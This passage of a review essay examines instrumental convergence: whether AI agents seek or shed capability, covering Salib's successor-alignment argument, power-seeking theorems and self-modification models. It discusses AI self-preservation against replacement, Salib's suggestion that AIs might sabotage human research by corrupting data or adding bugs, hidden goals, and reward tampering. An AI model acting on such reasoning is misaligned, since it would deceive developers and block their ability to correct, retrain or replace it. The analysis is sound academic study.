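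Salib points out that an agent couldn't count on undoing a modification that changed its goals, because the successor would want to keep the new ones. The original agent could reduce this danger by staying in control while it tested a modified copy, but it would need a test that could detect new goals even if the copy tried to hide them.

Agents that require a proof before they change themselves would also hesitate because of the Löbian obstacle, even if their successors had exactly the same goals.

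### Recognizing the danger before solving it

Salib's second claim is about the order in which a system gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself and solving alignment. If it can align its successors before it can improve itself, it has no reason to pause. If it can improve itself before it recognizes the danger, it will start improving itself and stop only once it recognizes the danger. Salib thinks a system will most likely recognize the danger first, then learn to improve itself, and only later solve alignment.

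Salib argues that each ability includes most of the one before. To improve itself deliberately, a system must know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently, which is enough to recognize the danger. It also needs expertise in machine learning. Solving alignment is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. Salib adds that most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems and nobody has solved alignment.

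On this basis, Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, progress would not pause, but humans would probably solve alignment soon too.

The weak point in Salib's argument is the step from understanding a danger to acting on it. The paper, first posted in May 2023, cites GPT-4's ability to explain why one AI might threaten another, but a model can explain an argument without having stable goals to protect. All four models in Xu's 2026 experiment edited their own harnesses when a prompt asked them to. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because the edits didn't change the models' weights and probably posed little threat to whatever goals the models had.

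### Whether competition would force improvement

Even if every AI preferred not to improve itself, each might do so for fear that another would. Salib notes that this may be closer to a stag hunt than to a standard arms race. In a standard arms race, building is the best choice whatever others do, whereas in a stag hunt, cooperation is best for everyone but risky for anyone who cooperates alone.

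Suppose an agent that holds back gets 3 if all the others hold back too, and 0 if any of them builds a successor. An agent that builds one gets 2 if it is the only builder and 1 otherwise. If r is the chance that all the others hold back, holding back is worth 3r and building is worth 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r, so an agent should hold back only if r is above one half. If each agent independently holds back 90% of the time, r is 73% for an agent with three rivals but only 39% for an agent with nine.

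Salib expects AIs to cooperate better than humans partly because few of them will be able to improve themselves at first. They might also show each other their code, or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. Showing code could meet Schelling's conditions that others see and believe a commitment, if the other agents can understand the code and know that the agent really runs it.

Refusing to build a stronger successor keeps an AI from being replaced only if humans also stop building stronger AIs. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. But an AI that expects humans to replace it anyway has less to lose by building its own successor. In the earlier example, if the agent expects to achieve only 2 instead of 10 without building a successor, a 2% chance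 that the successor would share its goal is enough to justify building one.

Developers are trying to make AI more capable. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field interviewed 25 AI researchers and reports that leading companies increasingly prioritize making AI better at AI research. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic expects that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own. If one model refused to build a successor, its developer could retrain it or use another. This makes AI systems' preferences less likely to determine whether successors get built, though Salib may still be right about what those preferences would be.

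### Declining to grow and shrinking

An agent that refuses to build a successor keeps all its memory, code and skills. It may keep acquiring money or computing time, and the paperclip AI in Gans's model continues to improve its production methods. Refusing is evidence about whether agents will always seek greater intelligence, but the agent hasn't made itself less capable.

Refusing to build a stronger successor would become a self-modification if the agent deleted its own ability to build one. An agent might do this to convince its rivals that they could safely hold back. In the game of Chicken, a driver makes a similar commitment by throwing away the steering wheel, which pressures the other driver to swerve by leaving them with worse options. The agent's commitment would instead make cooperation safer, as in a stag hunt, and both sides could gain. But the agent would also lose the ability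 to build a successor after solving alignment, so it would have reason to prefer a restriction that it and its rivals could lift together.

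## What the cases show about instrumental convergence

An agent that deletes a module or throws away an option seems to contradict the rule that capable agents seek more capability. Whether it really does depends on which part of the argument behind the rule it contradicts. The argument that an agent has a reason to improve itself, whatever its goal, needs four premises:

1. More capability helps with most goals.
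2. The help is worth more than it costs.
3. The agent can tell which changes help.
4. The agent acts on what it can tell.

Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, so a case weakens the argument only if it shows that one of these premises often fails for ordinary goals.

### Whether capability helps with most goals

Several theorists have tried to prove something like this premise. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows the plan that collects the most reward, counting each step's reward γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

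((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of (V(s) − R(s)).

Here V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward that the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can turn left and shut down for good, or turn right into a room with two spots and stay in either one indefinitely. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutting down, the robot collects the same reward forever, so the formula gives a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. In the room, it can settle in the better spot, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

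The main theorems count reward functions instead of averaging over them. If shutdown and the two spots in the room have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, a patient robot goes wherever the 3 is. That is the room in four of the six possible orders and shutdown in the other two. The orders that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the room, because swapping shutdown's reward with that of one particular spot turns each order that favours shutdown into one that favours the room, and no two orders become the same one.

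This argument works whenever the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other. Turner and colleagues call this a symmetry of the environment. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so many environments have this symmetry. In those environments, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions.

An agent that deletes a skill and gets nothing in return can reach only some of the outcomes it could reach before, so it never does better by deleting. This is a milder version of turning left. But most of the agents that chose to shrink got something in return. An agent that deletes its chess openings to make room for planning loses some outcomes and gains others. The theorem applies only if one set of outcomes contains a copy of the other.

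The theorems also assume an agent that always finds the best plan. Such an agent can't become more or less intelligent, so power in this model depends on where the agent is, not on how well it thinks. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to imperfect agents but haven't proved it. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

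### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reach a similar conclusion about resources. They model a universe of separate regions, where an agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without those resources. Every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

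In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives the regions different weights. Suppose region A contains two 1s, region B contains two 0s, and each 1 in B is worth 1. If the agent doesn't care about A, it burns both of A's bits to turn both of B's into 1s, for a total of 2. If each 1 in A is worth 0.4, it does the same, because its best alternative is to burn one of B's bits to change the other, for a total of 1.8. If each 1 in A is worth 0.6, the alternative gives 2.2, so the agent leaves A alone.

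Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can never harm an agent, since it can leave them unused. Bostrom's argument that information never has negative value relies on the same idea. Both arguments fail when other agents respond to what the agent has or knows, as in the game of Chicken, and neither of the two formal models includes such an opponent.

The resource model also has little to do with an agent's own intelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, for instance by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources. The model keeps the agent separate from the universe it acts on, so it doesn't represent anything inside the agent that could be reduced.

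### Criticisms of the theorems

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that power-seeking theorems give little support to fears that AI systems will disempower humanity. Much of the criticism also applies to the argument for self-improvement. Like the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that certain means would raise the chance of achieving many different goals, and that many agents will pursue those means. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people.

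According to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work supports the second claim for only three means if one assumes little about an agent's designers. These are keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Greater intelligence isn't one of them, although it might help with all three.

Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting states. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the robot can enter "Dreamland", a group of states in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning used to conclude that most robots avoid shutdown, 83% of robots would choose to stay in Dreamland forever. One could answer that a sensible agent would value the ten states alike because they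 are nearly the same, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to what an agent will do about shutdown.

It is also unclear how many options an agent loses when it loses a skill. An agent that deletes its program for opening images has lost one option if we count the program, or millions if we count the images it can no longer open.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent maximizes its own reward function, not a rearrangement of it. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values favour staying on. Counting rearrangements is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and designers don't choose goals by randomly rearranging values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and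 that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

The best recent defence of the premise is more modest than the original claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper with a more general model. In this model, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility. Its utility function is chosen at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. Tarsney concludes that such agents tend to pursue power, in several senses, and counts cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining it. But Tarsney proves that no such measure of power can rank every set of options. For example, if an agent has room for a translation program or an accounting program but not both, each opens up outcomes that the other doesn't, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say which choice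 gives it more power. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

The premise therefore holds best for pure losses, where an agent gives up an ability and gets nothing in return. Agents in the earlier cases hardly ever chose a pure loss, except by mistake. They made trades, and the formal results predict little about trades unless we know what the agent wants.

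### Which goals make capability too costly

An agent has reason to drop a skill if keeping it hinders the agent's goal more than it helps, but this may be rare. It should be most common when the goal is modest, because extra capability then helps little. Bostrom argues, however, that even an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever. After making them, it could keep checking that it counted correctly and that each one meets the specification.

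Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each check finds and fixes half of the remaining errors. If success is worth 1, the first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on, never reaching zero. If the agent loses nothing by checking, it never stops, and it can always use more computing power. If each check subtracts 0.0001 from the agent's score, it stops after six.

Bostrom's reply is correct only if using the resources sacrifices nothing the agent values. An electricity bill doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about paperclips, unless the money could have helped it make them. A modest goal can even reduce what the agent sacrifices, because once the paperclips are finished it has no other use for the money. So a modest goal gives an agent a reason to shrink only if the agent also has a reason to limit its use of resources, such as an objective that penalizes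 using memory or computing time.

The risk of an upgrade is different because it always matters by the agent's own standard. After six checks, the chance of an undetected error is about 0.016%. An upgrade with even a 0.1% chance of causing the agent to ruin the paperclips would add more risk than it could remove, so the agent should refuse it, however few resources it required. An agent that has almost achieved a limited goal therefore has a good reason to stop improving itself, though not to make itself less capable.

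Designers could instead build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, as Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. Such an agent doesn't need to keep checking. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful sub-agent is a reliable way to pass almost any threshold, so the agent might still expand.

### How narrow an agent must be to do without a world model

A theorem about world models gives some idea of how much an agent can discard. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals, such as reaching a workshop and then pressing a switch. The number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose an agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can only watch its choices can then estimate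 the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses a series of either-or goals. Suppose pushing a jammed door opens it 30% of the time. A researcher asks the agent to push it 100 times and to choose, with its first move, whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches when k is about 30, so the researcher can infer that the probability is about 30%.

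If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and 3.3 points for depth 501. An agent that is good at many long tasks must therefore contain fairly accurate information about how its environment works, and it can't remain good at all of them if it discards that information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't observe everything, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

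Narrow agents can get by with knowing less about their environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two doors needs to know which is more likely to open, but not how likely either is. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with one long task, such as keeping a firm's accounts, because the proof requires an agent that can pursue different goals on request. An accounting agent presumably needs to know how accounts work, but perhaps not much else.

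Even a general agent does not need to know about rare events. If an action has a particular result only 0.1% of the time, the bound for depth 51 allows an error of about 0.67 percentage points, more than six times the probability of that result. The agent could treat the result as impossible and still meet the standard. Pruned networks similarly lose accuracy on unusual photographs, with little effect on their average score.

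The theorem is about the information an agent has, and it sets no minimum on how much memory the model takes up. Because the theorem treats the agent as a black box, the information could be in the agent's network or in a file it consults. An agent could therefore make itself much smaller without becoming less general if it found a more compact way to store what it knows.

An agent is therefore most likely to give up capabilities when its goals are short-term or cover a single kind of work, and its objective penalizes it for the capabilities it keeps. Many of today's systems have objectives like that, but Bostrom was mainly concerned with agents whose goals are open-ended.

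### Whether the agent can tell which changes help

An agent can also become less capable by misjudging an edit to itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask what an agent must take into account to avoid this. At every step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow next. It can change the policy directly or by changing its utility function.

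In the example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Suppose it wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and it values each game 10% less than the one before. If it doesn't make this edit, it can expect a total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose that after the edit it would have no reason to choose good moves and would win only 5% of its games. The table shows how three types of agent would value the edit.

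| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Value of no edit | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because its later self will rate every game as a perfect success. The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the edit will change how it plays, so it is indifferent and might make the edit by accident. Only the realistic agent sees that it would soon start losing if it made the edit. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function.

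The hedonistic agent can still play chess well at first, but it no longer has a reason to play well, or to keep the skill if it runs short of memory.

Even a realistic agent with ordinary goals may choose to become worse at learning. Suppose it is confident that one action yields a reward of 0.6 and another yields 0.5, and its designers make it try the second action 10% of the time in case it is wrong. By its own estimate, this loses 0.01 per step, so it has a reason to remove the requirement. If it does, and the second action actually yields 0.9, it will never find out. Everitt and colleagues warn of this problem. They also warn that an agent whose designers want it to keep learning what to value may modify itself to stop, because new values would lead it away from its present ones.

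The theorem assumes that the agent predicts the effects of each edit exactly. An agent that predicts them poorly can harm itself even when it judges edits by the right goal. This happened to Luna, the model that kept shortening its own working history in Xu's experiment. Its cuts were meant to improve its results, but it treated the damage from each one as a reason to cut further.

An agent needs more accurate predictions when more of the possible edits are harmful. Suppose a helpful edit gains 10, a harmful one loses 10, and the agent classifies 80% of both kinds correctly. If half of the edits it considers are helpful, it gains an average of 3 per edit considered. If only one in ten is helpful, the helpful edits it accepts make up 8% of all edits considered and the harmful ones 18%, so it loses an average of 1 per edit. An agent that knew this would do better not to edit itself until it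 had a more reliable test. Agents that insist on proof reject changes that would have helped, because of the Löbian obstacle.

Failures of judgment show that an agent can make itself worse while trying to improve. They are evidence against predictions that self-improvement will go smoothly, but not against the claim that agents have a reason to attempt it. They may become rarer as agents get better at predicting the effects of their edits. In Xu's experiment, the stronger model did much better than Luna, though it also made a harmful edit.

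### Whether the agent acts on what it knows

An agent might know that an edit would help with one of its goals and still not make it. The edit may harm its other goals, just as robbing a bank could make a person money but harm their other goals. Its designers may have forbidden certain edits. It may also fear, as Salib argues, that an improved version would turn against it. Thorstad mentions the more basic doubt that AI systems may not be well described as having goals and optimizing for them.

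When this premise fails, the agent usually stays as it is. To become less capable, it would need a reason to give something up. The bank example explains why agents might not seek all the power they could use, which is the question Thorstad cares about, but it doesn't explain why they would give up capabilities they already have.

Xu's experiment provides little evidence about this premise, because a prompt had asked for the edits.

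### Losing internal capacity while gaining external power

An agent can become smaller and more powerful at the same time, which gives defenders of instrumental convergence a strong reply to many of the cases. Turner and colleagues measure power by what an agent can bring about, whether the means are inside or outside the agent.

Suppose an agent can do 60 kinds of job, 10 of which require a translation program. It deletes the program, subscribes to a translation service instead, and uses the freed memory to do five new kinds of job. The agent now has less code of its own but can do 65 kinds of job. The same reasoning applies to an agent that shortens its history but keeps the full record on disk.

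But someone else can withdraw outside help. If the translation service closes or cuts the agent off, the agent can do only 55 kinds of job, fewer than before the exchange. Judged only by the number of kinds of job the agent can do, the exchange is worthwhile if the service is available more than half the time. An agent in conflict with the people who supply the service may have access to it much less often, so keeping its own program may be the better choice.

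The reply can also explain away too much, because if any gain makes up for a loss of capability, no loss could count against the thesis. To avoid this, one has to decide in advance which tasks to count and how much the agent may rely on outside help. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes both cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition, so an agent that gives up its own abilities to acquire more resources fits one item and departs from the other. The reply is therefore a better defense of the claim that agents seek power than of the claim that they seek greater intelligence. This offers little reassurance to people who worry about powerful AI, because an agent doesn't need a large neural network to control many servers.

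Commitments are harder to reconcile with the defence. A driver who wins a game of Chicken by throwing away the steering wheel can no longer choose where to go. This reduces the driver's power as Turner and colleagues define it, averaged over many possible goals, but it was the right choice for the driver's actual goal. An agent that is sure of its goal can rationally give up general power for a better chance of achieving that goal. Such cases count against the claim that capability always helps, though most of them are narrow.

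Defenders of instrumental convergence can also set aside most of the capability losses that outside optimizers cause, since the affected systems didn't choose them. This removes most of the best-measured cases from the argument.

These cases still affect how the thesis applies in practice. The thesis is about what agents would do across a wide range of goals, but designers and training algorithms determine which agents exist and what they are good at. If developers mostly build systems with short-term, single-purpose objectives, an argument about agents with open-ended goals may be sound but apply to few real systems.
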